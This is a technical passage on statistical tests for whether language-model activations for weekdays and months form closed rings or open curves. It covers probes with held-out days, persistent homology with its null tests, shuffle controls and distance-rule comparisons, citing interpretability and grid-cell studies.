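*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. Low selectivity is inconclusive for circles too, but high selectivity is weaker evidence of a circle than the review suggests, because an open arc can also produce it. With two components, seven days on a half-circle arc give an R² of 0.89, against 0.33 for a random order, even though the arc has a wide gap between Sunday and Monday.

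The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would let it answer correctly without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gave every position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control.

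### Holding out whole days

Researchers often train a probe on some prompts and test it on others. If all seven days of the week appear in both sets, this tests only whether each day's cluster of activations is stable across sentences. A stronger test is to fit the probe only to prompts about six of the days and predict the angle of the remaining day.

If the seven day clusters are equidistant, a probe trained on six of them predicts an angle that is wrong by 180 degrees for the held-out day, whichever day that is. The line from the centre of the six training clusters to the held-out cluster is perpendicular to every difference among the six. The probe therefore learns nothing about that direction and predicts the average of the six training targets. Because all seven targets add up to zero, this average lies exactly opposite the correct point, at one sixth of the radius.

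The table shows scores for the shapes from earlier sections, without noise or any limit on components. If several maps fit equally well, the calculation uses the one with the smallest weights. A negative score means the map does worse than always predicting the centre of the circle.

| Shape | R² on fitted days | R² on held-out days |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Closed random walk | 1.00 | 0.86 |
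| Open random walk | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Half-circle arc | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Equidistant clusters | 1.00 | −0.36 |
| Straight line | 0.33 | −0.57 |

Holding out days distinguishes the ring from the clusters more clearly than from an open curve. On the open walk, the probe places each held-out day from Tuesday to Saturday midway between its neighbours' targets, at exactly the right angle. It misplaces only the ends, putting Monday at Tuesday's position and Sunday at Saturday's. On the closed walk, it gets all seven angles right. Researchers should therefore report the errors for Monday and Sunday separately, since only those errors show whether the week closes.

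Štefánik and colleagues tested probes on six models by holding out one day or month at a time. Their new probe identified 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months in every model, while the earlier sinusoidal probe identified 3 to 7 days and 5 to 10 months. These are each probe's best validation scores, so they may be somewhat optimistic. The new probe's one error was always the first label, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December, which suggests a flaw in how the probe handles zero. The results are strong evidence against unordered clusters but weaker evidence of a closed loop, because the probe learns its own frequencies and could use waves that don't complete a whole cycle in a week.

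The method is much more informative with more labels. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) used it to find the sphere mentioned earlier, which represents 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They put each object into 25 prompts about what lies near it in the night sky, then predicted its position using a regression fitted to the other 187. In six of seven models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median error was between 12 and 21 degrees. With eight components and 188 labels, the R² expected by chance is only 8/187, or 0.04, even when no objects are held out.

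### Other periods and other curves

If a weekly circle is special, a probe for it should do better than probes for other periods. Seven days allow only two other periods, 3.5 and 2⅓ days, whose circles place every third and every second day side by side, respectively. The three circles together span all six dimensions, so with q components their R² values on the fitted class means add up to q/2, whatever the activations look like. With five components the total is 2.5, so even if the weekly circle scores 1, the other two average 0.75. With two components the total is 1, and a flat ring scores 1 for the weekly circle and 0 for the other two.

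Fu and colleagues also trained their classifiers for n mod T on existing models, for every T from 2 to 10. On held-out numbers, the GPT-2 classifiers had a kappa above 98 for T = 2, 5 and 10 but −9, slightly worse than chance, for T = 7. Llama-3-8B also scored 99.8 for T = 3, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 84 for T = 7 and 92 for T = 9. The classifiers' successes are more convincing because they can fail. Scores below zero are probably a side effect of smooth embeddings, because the numbers closest to 500, for example, all leave a different remainder from 500 when divided by 7.

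A periodic probe should also be compared with probes for curves that don't repeat. For the days of the week, a fair comparison replaces the cosine and sine with the day's number and its square. These two terms already explain 81 percent of the circle's variance, and adding the cube raises this to 98 percent. A probe can therefore map an open curve in three dimensions onto an almost perfect circle. The circular and polynomial targets differ most at the ends of the week, so a small advantage for the circle in overall R² is hard to interpret.

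Berdnikov and Liokumovich had a similar problem, because a flat star chart and a sphere share some coordinates. They looked for the coordinate that distinguishes the chart from the sphere, a longitude that jumps where the two edges of the map should meet. When they modelled the distances between objects in the top eight components, this coordinate had a weight of zero or less, which is evidence against the flat chart.

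### Scanning many periods

Someone who tries 150 periods at 32 layers and reports the best R² has run 4,800 related tests. To correct for this, researchers can run a permutation test on the highest score, refitting the probes for every period and layer after each shuffle. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) applies the same principle to a single probe, repeating the whole procedure with the same training and test splits for each shuffle. For numbers, the shuffle should also preserve smooth trends, for the same reason as when testing a Fourier spectrum.

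Feucht and colleagues found clear peaks in R² at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and a broad band of high scores at longer periods. The band is expected because their sums ran only from 2 to 398. Over that range, a wave of period 100 completes about four cycles, and waves of any period from about 80 to 134 differ from it by at most one cycle. One can't single out 50 or 100 from the probe scores alone. Feucht and colleagues chose them partly because they fit a base-10 number system.

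The correction should cover every choice that depended on the score, including the prompts. Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept prompts about closeness in the night sky because they gave better results. With general prompts, such as ones about an object's age or discovery, the top eight components contained almost no trace of the sphere.

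## Persistent homology: testing for a loop without choosing a plane

Persistent homology tests for loops at all scales at once, using only the distances between points. It doesn't need the labels that probes require or the plane that most tests on angles require, and it can use every dimension of the activations.

### How a loop is born and dies

The usual method builds a Vietoris–Rips complex, which joins every pair of points at most a distance ε apart and fills in the triangle between any three points that are all joined to one another. As ε increases from zero, a loop is born when a chain of edges closes around a hole, and it dies when triangles have filled the hole. Software records the value of ε at each loop's birth and death, and researchers draw the results as bars (a barcode) or as points on a plot of death against birth (a persistence diagram). Short-lived loops lie near the diagonal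 of the diagram.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Adjacent days are 2 sin(π/7) = 0.87 apart, so seven edges form a heptagon at ε = 0.87. At 1.56, edges also connect days two steps apart. This fills seven triangles, such as Monday–Tuesday–Wednesday, which form a band around the hole without covering it. At 1.95, edges connect days three steps apart, and triangles such as Monday–Wednesday–Friday cover the hole. The loop persists from 0.87 to 1.95. With twelve months, it persists from 0.52 to 1.73, when triangles such as January–May–September appear.

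Seven points along a semicircle have no loop at any scale. The distance between two points grows with the number of steps between them, so when a new edge appears, the points between its ends are already joined to both ends and the triangles fill in at once. The same is true of a straight line and of the open random walk, even though two of the walk's principal components trace a loop. Seven equidistant clusters have no loop either, because all their edges and triangles appear together.

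These are the births and deaths for seven days, with the distance from Monday to Tuesday set to 1:

| Shape | Born | Dies | Death ÷ birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Closed random walk | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Circular arc with one gap twice as wide as the rest | 1.85 | 2.41 | 1.31 |
| Half-circle arc | No loop | | |
| Straight line or open random walk | No loop | | |
| Equidistant clusters | No loop | | |

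An arc that nearly closes produces a loop, which is born when ε reaches the width of the gap. If the days are evenly spaced along a circular arc, there is a loop whenever the angle between Sunday and Monday is less than three times the angle between other neighbours. For twelve months, the limit is six times. The ε at which the loop is born equals the typical distance between neighbours on an even ring but exceeds it on a nearly closed arc, so the two are worth comparing.

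The method also ignores the points' labels. A ring of days in alphabetical order has the same barcode as one in calendar order, so a loop is not evidence of calendar order. Shuffling the labels can't provide a p-value either, because it leaves the barcode unchanged.

### From a loop to an angle

A barcode doesn't show where each point lies on the loop. In 2011, de Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson published a method called circular coordinates, which gives each point's position as an angle. Grande and Meilă (2026) describe the construction and its later variants in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*.

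The first step is to choose an ε at which the loop is alive. The next is to give every edge a direction and a whole number, so that the numbers cancel around each filled triangle but add up to 1 around the loop. Such an assignment is called a cocycle. For the heptagon, we can put 1 on the edge from Sunday to Monday and 0 on the other six. The last step spreads this jump as evenly as possible. If the edge from i to j has the number α_ij, we look for positions θ that minimise

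Σ (θ_j − θ_i + α_ij)²

over all edges, and keep only the fractional part of each θ. For the heptagon, this puts Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1/7 of a turn, and so on up to Sunday at 6/7.

Finding these angles doesn't require knowing the calendar order of the days. If the angles put the days in that order, the exact test of cyclic order therefore still gives a p-value of 1/360, provided calendar order wasn't used to choose the loop or the scale.

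The angles can fail to show a gap, however, because the formula gives every edge the same weight, whatever its length. If the gap between Sunday and Monday is slightly less than twice as wide as the others, the only edges when the loop is born are the seven between neighbouring days, and the angles are exactly evenly spaced.

Detecting a loop also doesn't establish which variable it represents. Grande and Meilă note that a loop in brain recordings could reflect an animal's head direction, its direction of movement or something unrelated. Their method, CIRCOL, takes a list of candidate angles and identifies which, if any, go around the detected loop. For a cloud of activations, one candidate could be the angle of the weekday.

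### Confidence bands

Short loops appear by chance in almost any large cloud of points, so researchers need a way to decide which bars are long enough to matter. Fasy, Lecci and colleagues proposed several in *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (2013). One of them draws many subsamples from the data. For each subsample, it measures the distance from every data point to the nearest point in the subsample and records the largest. It then takes the value that only 5 percent of subsamples exceed and doubles it to get c.

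A stability theorem limits how far births and deaths can move when the points move. This justifies treating a loop as noise if shifts of size c could make its birth and death coincide.

The subsampling test can't work for seven class means. Every smaller subsample omits at least one day, and on the unit circle that day is at least 0.87 from the nearest remaining day. Doubling that distance gives a cutoff c of at least 1.74, but the loop's lifetime is only 1.08, so the test would count even a perfect ring as noise.

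*An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (2017) notes that bands based on the stability theorem are often wider than necessary. An alternative is the bottleneck bootstrap, which resamples the data and compares the resulting diagrams directly. It measures the difference between two diagrams by the smallest shift that matches every loop in one to a loop in the other or to the diagonal.

For weekdays, researchers could resample whole sentence templates, as they can for angles, to see how much the loop's birth and death vary. This would not make up for having only seven points. *On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* (2013) says that bootstrap intervals can serve as hypothesis tests but leaves the power of such tests an open question.

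### A universal null distribution

Another approach is to work out how long loops in pure noise tend to persist. *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2023) measures each loop by the ratio π = death/birth instead of the difference. The ratio doesn't depend on the units, or on whether a paper measures ε as the distance between points or as the radius of a ball around each point. It is also less sensitive to outliers. In one example, a few stray points form a loop that persists from 2 to 4, while a tight group of points forms one that persists from 0.2 to 0.675. The stray loop lasts about four times as long, but its ratio is only 2, compared with 3.4 for the tight one.

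For the Vietoris–Rips construction, they transform each ratio into

ℓ = log log π − (mean of log log π over all loops) − 0.577,

and conjecture that in noise ℓ always follows the same distribution, which gives p = exp(−e^ℓ). This can be rewritten as

p = exp(−0.561 · log π / G),

where G is the geometric mean of log π over all the loops. A loop is significant if the logarithm of its ratio is far above what is typical for the diagram. To correct for testing m loops at once, Bobrowski and Skraba require p to be below 0.05/m. With 100 loops, log π has to be about 13.5 times G.

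The evidence for the conjecture is experimental. The conjecture held for random points from many shapes and distributions, random walks, patches of photographs, and 384-dimensional embeddings of the sentences in a book. It failed for very evenly spaced points, such as a slightly perturbed grid.

The test needs a diagram with many loops, because it estimates the noise from the other loops. If there is only one loop, G equals log π, and p is exp(−0.561) = 0.57 whatever the ratio. A perfect ring of seven days or twelve months has only one loop, so it always gets this p-value.

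An earlier version of the work, *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (Bobrowski and Skraba, 2022), includes experiments on shapes that nearly close. Bobrowski and Skraba sampled 1,000 points from an annulus (a flat disc with a round hole) and then cut a strip out of it, so that it no longer formed a loop. With a cut 0.15 wide, the test still found a significant loop (p = 0.008). This false positive means that an open arc with a narrow gap can pass as a ring. With a cut 0.25 wide, p rose to 0.16. The width at which the test stops making this error is uncertain because, according to the paper's text, the test rejects the false loop perfectly from a width of about 0.15.

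The test can also miss a real hole. In a complete annulus with an outer radius of 1, it detected a hole of radius 0.4 (p = 0.008) but not one of radius 0.2 (p = 0.076).

The test can detect a gap of 0.25 among 1,000 points because that gap is much wider than the usual space between neighbours. When the points are the seven days of the week, all the gaps are large, and there are only six others to compare with the gap between Sunday and Monday.

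### Simulated clouds without loops

When a diagram is too small for the universal law, researchers can simulate the null hypothesis. In *Certified Mapper*, Vejdemo-Johansson and Leshchenko (2018) generate N − 1 random point clouds from a shape without holes and find the longest bar in each. If the real cloud's longest bar has rank r among all N, counting from the shortest, then p = (N − r + 1)/N. They suggest drawing the random clouds uniformly from a box slightly larger than the range of the real data.

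They also cover testing many clouds at once, as when someone tries every layer of a model. They put the bar lengths for each cloud on a common scale, then compare the largest value in the real data with the largest value in each round of simulations.

In their preliminary simulations, the ratio of death to birth, which Bobrowski and Skraba use, did not noticeably differ between clouds with and without a signal, so they used the length of the bar instead. The two tests also differ in other ways, and it seems sensible to report both measures.

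Points drawn uniformly from a box are a poor null model for activations with thousands of dimensions. They are almost equidistant and form only very short-lived loops, so real activations could have longer-lived loops just because they are concentrated in fewer dimensions. Null data with the same covariance as the activations are a stricter comparison.

### The torus of grid cells

The best-known use of persistent homology on neural activity concerns grid cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is at any of the places in a hexagonal pattern. The pattern repeats in two directions, so one theory predicts that the joint activity of a group of these cells lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity.

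Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, applied persistent homology to six groups of 66 to 189 grid cells in rats. For each group, they took the 15,000 moments with the most activity and reduced them to six principal components. They then selected 1,200 representative points and computed distances that adjust for how crowded each point's neighbourhood is. All six groups had the four long bars of a torus while the rats explored an open arena.

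To test whether these bars were longer than chance would produce, they shifted each neuron's recording in time by a random amount, moving whatever ran past the end to the beginning. This preserves each neuron's firing pattern but destroys the coordination between neurons. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 shuffled datasets, and each of the four bars was longer than the corresponding bar in every shuffle.

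They reported this as P < 0.001. With S shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(S + 1), or 1/1,001 for 1,000 shuffles, because the real data count as one more equally likely arrangement under the null hypothesis. Someone who tests 32 layers and divides the 0.05 threshold by 32 needs at least 639 shuffles for any layer to pass. Gardner and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic because the statistics of barcodes are not well established.

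Because other spaces have similar barcodes, they also used circular coordinates to assign each moment a position on the torus, and found that most cells fired around a single position. Cells kept these positions when the rats moved to a different track. The torus also persisted in five of the six groups during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, when the animals weren't moving through space.

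The cause of the torus is less settled. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) concluded from real data and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear. A barcode alone also can't show whether periodic inputs, such as the direction of an animal's head, imposed a structure or the network generated it itself. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* distinguishes these two cases.

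Shuffle controls have since become part of software such as the toolkit presented in *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026), which also computes barcodes and circular coordinates from neural recordings.

Null data can also be made by shuffling spikes instead of shifting them in time. *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (Bodnia, Basart and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on small cultures of brain tissue, treating each neuron as a point and one minus the correlation between two neurons as the distance between them. The shuffle kept the number of spikes from each neuron and the number in each millisecond, and changed only which neurons fired together. The null data therefore kept the tissue's bursts, which involve many neurons and could produce structure by themselves. With 100 shuffles per dataset, 14 of 18 datasets had significantly more loop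 structure than the null data. The two smallest networks, with 25 and 28 neurons, did not.

### Which shuffles work for language models

A language model's activations for the days of the week come from separate prompts, so they have no time axis to shift along. The nearest equivalent would be to put the seven class means in calendar order and shift the values in each dimension by a separate random amount, with Sunday wrapping round to Monday. This would be a serious mistake because the shifts themselves create loops.

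Suppose the days lie on a straight line whose direction involves thousands of dimensions. In each dimension, the values change steadily from Monday to Sunday, then jump back. Shifting moves this jump to a random place in the week. For two days d steps apart, the squared difference is proportional to d² if the jump falls outside the interval between them, which happens for 7 − d of the seven shifts, and to (7 − d)² for the other d shifts. The average is

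[(7 − d)d² + d(7 − d)²]/7 = d(7 − d).

This is the same for d and 7 − d, so Sunday is now as close to Monday as Tuesday is. The shuffled days form a ring with the same distances as the closed random walk, even though the real days were on a line. If the real days do form a flat ring, each dimension is a wave, and shifting a wave changes only its phase. The shuffled data then form almost the same ring, so the test has no power.

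Time shifts work for the rats because a recording is long and the animal's path is irregular, so a shifted neuron no longer lines up with the others. These are the alternatives for seven class means:

| Shuffle | What happens to the means | What a significant loop rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the names of the days | The barcode stays the same | Nothing |
| Shift each dimension along the week | They form a ring | Nothing useful |
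| Shuffle the labels within each sentence template, then average again | They differ only by noise | The day has no effect |
| Shuffle the seven values separately in each dimension | They become nearly equidistant | The dimensions vary independently |

The last two are valid tests, but their null hypotheses are easy to reject. In a space with thousands of dimensions, data generated under either null are usually nearly equidistant points, whose loops are very short-lived. A nearly closed arc would therefore lead to rejection as easily as a ring would. Ruling out an arc requires null data simulated from open curves with a realistic gap and realistic noise.

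Bodnia and colleagues' shuffle requires binary data, but activations are not binary. It could suit sparse autoencoder features, since most of them are zero for any given token. The shuffle would then preserve how often each feature is active and how many are active at once.

### Noise, outliers and the choice of distance

Persistent homology avoids choosing a plane, but it includes the noise in every dimension. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, use a simple circle to show how much this noise can interfere. In two dimensions, noise pushes some points into the middle, so the hole fills up earlier. In many dimensions, the middle stays empty, but the noise makes all distances similar.

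One experiment used a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 added to each coordinate. The noise adds about 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to every squared distance, while the circle contributes at most 4. For a densely sampled circle, the ratio of death to birth falls to roughly √(9.25/6.25), or 1.2. In the experiment, the true loop was no longer distinguishable from the spurious ones.

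For seven class means on the unit circle, if noise adds V to each squared distance, the ratio becomes

√[(3.80 + V)/(0.75 + V)].

This ratio is 2.25 without noise and falls to 1.74 when V equals the squared distance between neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found that the preceding words shift the activations, so a cloud of single activations from web text is noisier than the class means.

More data normally make a loop easier to detect, because they fill in gaps and the loop is born earlier. With n points evenly spaced on a circle, the ratio of death to birth is about 0.28n once n is large. Bobrowski and Skraba saw the effect of sample size in a set of 3-by-3-pixel patches from photographs, where earlier work had found five loops. Their test nearly always detected the main loop but found others only in larger samples, and it detected the fifth only some of the time, because sparse stretches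 in that loop delay its birth. Gupta and colleagues report that the spaces between weekdays are empty. If so, extra prompts about weekdays won't help in the same way, because the loop can't be born until ε spans those spaces.

Damrich and colleagues handle noise by changing how distance is measured. They link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure distances within this network. Shortest-path distance is fragile, because a single stray link across the ring can destroy the loop, so they recommend measures based on random walks, which take all routes into account. One is effective resistance, which is proportional to the average number of steps a random walker needs to go from one point to another and back, with a correction for large networks. These measures did better than ordinary distance on simulated shapes and also revealed the cell-cycle loop in gene-activity data. They suit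 clouds of hundreds or thousands of activations, but seven means are too few to form a useful network.

Another remedy is to reduce the data with PCA first. Gardner and colleagues needed this step to show the torus clearly. But keeping too few components brings back the problem that persistent homology was meant to avoid. For example, the method would find a loop in a long open random walk if only the second and third components were kept, because that projection contains one. Seven class means span only six dimensions, so keeping six components loses nothing.

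A single outlier can make a loop look much weaker when there are few points. In the word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues studied, "May" was far out of place. If the other eleven months were evenly spaced on the unit circle and May were far from it, the loop would be born only when April joins June, at 1.00 instead of 0.52. The ratio of death to birth would fall from 3.35 to 1.73.

The ratio also depends on the formula for distance. One minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors of equal length is proportional to their *squared* distance, so using it changes the weekday ring's ratio from 2.25 to 5.05. The ranking of the distances and the list of loops stay the same, but a cutoff for one measure does not apply to the other. Centring the activations also changes the cosines. If all seven days share a large common component, the angles between them are small and mostly reflect the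 part of the activation unrelated to the day.

### Loops reported in trained networks

Researchers have only recently applied persistent homology to claims about circles in language models, and there are few results. It's easier to use in networks trained on modular addition, where every pair of input numbers gives another point. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) counts connected pieces, loops and cavities in such networks. These counts, called Betti numbers, are (1, 0, 0) for a disc, (1, 1, 0) for a circle and (1, 2, 1) for a torus, so they can distinguish the shapes that different theories of the computation predict at each layer.

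Other papers use barcodes to summarise activations without looking for a particular circle. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) computes the connected pieces and loops in clouds of token activations to track how a model's representations change. *TIPS* (2026) does the same for the tokens of a single question, as part of a method for handling ill-posed questions. Loops in such clouds could come from many properties of the text, so they are not evidence that the model represents a cyclic concept.

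*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) tracks Betti numbers across layers to study how models represent time horizons. It treats one connected piece with no loops as the signature of a one-dimensional curve. But a disc and a shapeless blob have the same Betti numbers as such a curve, so the absence of a loop doesn't establish a line. Showing a line requires other measurements, such as how distances grow along the supposed order.

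The most direct test of a ring is in *Context Is King* (2026), which used prompts to impose a cycle or a tree on arbitrary tokens. For the cycle, the longest-lived loop among the average activations lasted 8 to 11 times as long as the longest-lived loop in an equal number of random points with the same dimension. For the tree, the ratio was 2.0 in one model and 4.7 in another. To its authors' knowledge, the paper was the first to use persistent homology to detect the topology of a concept in a language model.

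The difference between the cycle and the tree is good evidence that the prompts changed the shape of the activations. The multiples over random points are less convincing, because one tree scored 4.7 even though distances along a perfect tree produce no loops. Random points are a weak baseline, particularly in many dimensions. *Context Is King* uses the barcodes only as confirmation, since 7 to 12 points produce very few bars. It relies mainly on comparing the distances with those expected for each shape and on a measure of whether the ends meet. An imposed chain with two separate ends would have been a harder control than the tree, because a chain can produce a loop if it bends far enough.

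## Deciding between a ring, a line, an open arc and clusters

Activations that fit a circle may fit another shape just as well, so researchers who claim that months form a circle are implicitly comparing it with other shapes, even if they test only the circle. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested only the line. It trained linear probes to read the day, month and year as positions along straight axes, and inferred that models represent days and months less robustly than years. But a linear probe for the month's number can reach an R² of 0.63 on a perfect flat ring of months, so a middling score could come from months that lie only roughly along a line or from months that form a good ring.

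To compare shapes directly, researchers can see which of the distance rules from the first section best matches the measured distances.

### The pairs that matter

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart, including Sunday and Monday. If they are evenly spaced from Monday to Sunday along a half-circle of the same radius, neighbouring days are 0.52 apart, but Sunday is 2.0 from Monday.

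Seven days make 21 pairs, but only six help to distinguish a ring from a line. These are the pairs four or more steps apart, such as Monday and Friday, which have a shorter route through the weekend. For the other 15, the shortest route around the ring is also the route along the line. Among months, 15 of the 66 pairs help to distinguish the two shapes. The remaining pairs mostly help to distinguish ordered shapes from unordered clusters.

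Noise in the class means biases every distance between them upward. Researchers can remove this bias by splitting the sentence templates into two halves and computing the vector from the Monday mean to the Tuesday mean separately in each. The inner product of the two vectors estimates the squared distance, and because the errors in the two halves are independent, they add nothing to it on average.

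All these distances are between class means. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that individual activations need not lie near a line even when one component explains most of the variance among class means. Similarly, individual activations need not lie near a ring even when their class means do.

### The wrap-around test

The most direct test of closure is to check whether the ends meet, as in the section on PCA. *Context Is King* uses a closure ratio, which is the distance between the last and first labels divided by the typical distance between neighbours. The ratio is about 1 for a ring and well above 1 for an open curve.

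The paper also computes the rank correlation between the measured distances and each of two rules, one circular and one linear, then subtracts the linear correlation from the circular one. For seven labels, the difference would be +0.38 if the distances followed the circular rule perfectly and −0.38 if they followed the linear one perfectly.

*Context Is King* tested both measures on orders whose closure the researchers controlled. Its prompts gave the days of the week a new, scrambled order, and varied whether the last day led back to the first. These are the averages over three scrambles for two large models:

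| What the prompt contains | Closure ratio, Gemma-31B | Circular minus linear, Gemma-31B | Closure ratio, Qwen-27B | Circular minus linear, Qwen-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A numbered list | 2.09 | −0.06 | 1.96 | −0.29 |
| The list, with the two end days also mentioned together | 2.19 | −0.10 | 1.84 | −0.25 |
| The list, with a rule that the last position leads to the first | 1.47 | +0.06 | 1.85 | −0.30 |
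| The list, with a rule that names the last day and then the first | 1.09 | +0.16 | 1.36 | −0.08 |

The second row is a control. The closure ratio depends heavily on one pair of days, so a prompt that puts those two words side by side might bring the two days closer together without making a ring. In Gemma, mentioning them together did not have this effect, while a rule about positions partly closed the loop. In Qwen, the order stayed partly open even with the most explicit rule. The closure ratio therefore reflects real differences in closure, and a model can fall between a line and a ring.

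### Circular distance with linear distance held fixed

A regression uses all the pairs instead of one. For days i and j, let l be the number of steps between them from Monday to Sunday, and c the number of steps by the shorter way around the week. The model is

D = β₀ + β_c · c + β_l · l + error,

where D is the measured distance. The coefficient β_c measures how distance grows with circular separation among pairs with the same linear separation, and β_l does the reverse. These are the coefficients for the exact shapes, with the distance from Monday to Tuesday set to 1:

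| Shape | β_c (circular) | β_l (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ring | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Closed random walk | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Half-circle arc | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Open random walk | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Straight line | 0 | 1 |
| Equidistant clusters | 0 | 0 |

A linear coefficient near zero together with a clearly positive circular coefficient distinguishes the closed shapes. A positive circular coefficient alone does not establish a ring, because the half-circle arc has a larger one than the closed random walk. On any curve that bends, distance grows more slowly as the labels get further apart, and the circular term fits part of this slowdown.

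The usual standard errors for these coefficients are too small because the 21 distances come from only seven points, so moving one day changes six distances. Shuffling the day labels accounts for this dependence, but it tests only whether the days have any order. To see whether β_l is close to zero, researchers can resample whole templates and recompute β_l each time.

### When a ring and a line coexist

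A line, an arc and a ring can all be special cases of one model. Place the days along a circle of radius r with an angle φ between neighbours. For two days l steps apart, the squared distance is

D² = 4r² sin²(lφ/2).

As φ approaches zero and r grows, the curve becomes a straight line. At φ = 30° it is the half-circle arc, and at φ = 51.4° it is the ring. Models related in this way are called nested, and we can choose between their shapes by estimating φ. Suppose resampling the templates gives a 95 percent interval from 49° to 54°. The gap between Sunday and Monday is 360° − 6φ, so it lies between 36° and 66°. That would rule out the half-circle, but not a slightly open ring.

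A ring can also coexist with a line, as in the number helix. Squared distances add up across perpendicular directions, so for the week this gives

D² = a · 4 sin²(πl/7) + b · l² + k.

Here a is the size of the ring, b is the size of the line, and k is a constant that puts all the days equally far apart, as clusters would. None can be negative. Setting b and k to zero leaves a pure ring, and setting a and b to zero leaves pure clusters. Deciding between a ring and a line then becomes a question of how much of each the activations contain.

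Even a small linear component opens the loop. If b is 2 percent of a and k is zero, the line accounts for only 7 percent of the variance, but Sunday is 38 percent further from Monday than Tuesday is. A plot of the ring's plane would still show a perfect circle. That plot would support the claim that the activations *contain* a circle, but in the full space the days lie on one turn of a helix, whose ends don't meet.

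A model with more terms always fits at least as well on the data used to fit it, so the comparison needs a correction. One option is the Akaike information criterion, 2p − 2 ln L, where p is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter has to raise ln L by more than 1 to improve the score. But computing L as if the 21 distances were independent exaggerates the evidence. A safer method is to fit each rule to half of the templates and compare the rules' errors on the other half.

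On held-out templates, a model that gives each day a free position will predict sentences better than a perfect-ring model whenever the real ring is slightly uneven and there are enough sentences. This is no reason to prefer unordered clusters, because the free positions may themselves form a ring. Holding out whole days, as in the section on probes, avoids this problem.

*Context Is King* also reports the effective dimension, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the i-th principal component. Calculating it doesn't require an order for the points. For seven points, one per day, it is 1 for a straight line, 1.5 for the half-circle arc, 2 for a flat ring and 6 for equidistant clusters. When prompts imposed a line on the days, the effective dimension averaged 1.5 in Gemma-31B and 2.7 in Qwen-27B. When prompts imposed a cycle, the averages were 4.0 and 3.8, close to the 4.0 of a closed random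 walk.

With no imposed order, the ordinary weekdays had effective dimensions of 4.8 and 5.0. This suggests they have a large cluster component as well as their circular order, although noise in the class means would also raise these values. The paper uses effective dimension to distinguish a line from a ring, but the measure can't show whether a curve closes, since an open random walk scores 2.3, higher than a flat ring.

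### Supervised multidimensional scaling

Tiblias and colleagues call their method for comparing such rules supervised multidimensional scaling. It finds coordinates that obey a given rule, then fits a linear map from activations to those coordinates, with a small penalty on large weights. The final step applies the map to held-out examples and computes the stress,

S = Σ (d̂ − d)² / Σ d²,

where d̂ is the distance between two projected activations, d is the distance the rule requires, and the sums run over pairs. Lower stress is better, but the paper reports −log S, so that higher is better. With the circular rule, the method is essentially a circular probe with a different score.

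They tested seven rules on questions about dates, times, durations and historical events. These are four of the rules' scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Rule | Dates in the year | Events of the 20th century | Times of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.21 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Half-circle | 2.04 | 2.07 | 1.08 |
| Line | 1.73 | 1.91 | 0.84 |
| Clusters | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The circle fit dates best, and the half-circle fit events between 1900 and 2000 best. The half-circle result is consistent with the earlier argument that the years of a century form an open curve. Durations and frequencies, such as "every 3 weeks", best matched a line with logarithmic spacing. Tiblias and colleagues note that their labels were also spaced logarithmically, so the dataset may have caused this result. The best-fitting shapes were mostly the same across three model families and, within Llama, from 3 to 70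 billion parameters.

They warn that the scores are often close. In ten-fold cross-validation repeated five times, the best rule was typically not significantly better than the next one to three. With 500 bootstrap resamples, the best rule was significantly better than every alternative on all tasks but one. However, their significance test treats each resample as a new observation, so running more resamples makes almost any difference significant. Because the resamples all come from the same few hundred activations, they show only that the ranking is stable for that dataset, not that it would hold in new data.

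A more basic problem is that chance scores differ between rules. If the projection places every example at a random point on the required shape, the expected score is about 0.41 for a line, 0.58 for a half-circle and 0.97 for a circle. The circle scores highest because distances between random points on it vary least relative to their size. The paper's controls with shuffled labels are consistent with this, scoring 0.81 to 1.00 for circles and 0.48 to 0.74 for half-circles.

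A shape can rank first even when no rule fits well. For historical events, the circle ranked first in the base versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B, but its scores of 0.88 and 0.84 were no better than chance for a circle. For times of day, the circle scored 1.21 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, but Tiblias and colleagues found no well-organised shape at the end of the prompt. They did find a clear circle at the token for the time itself.

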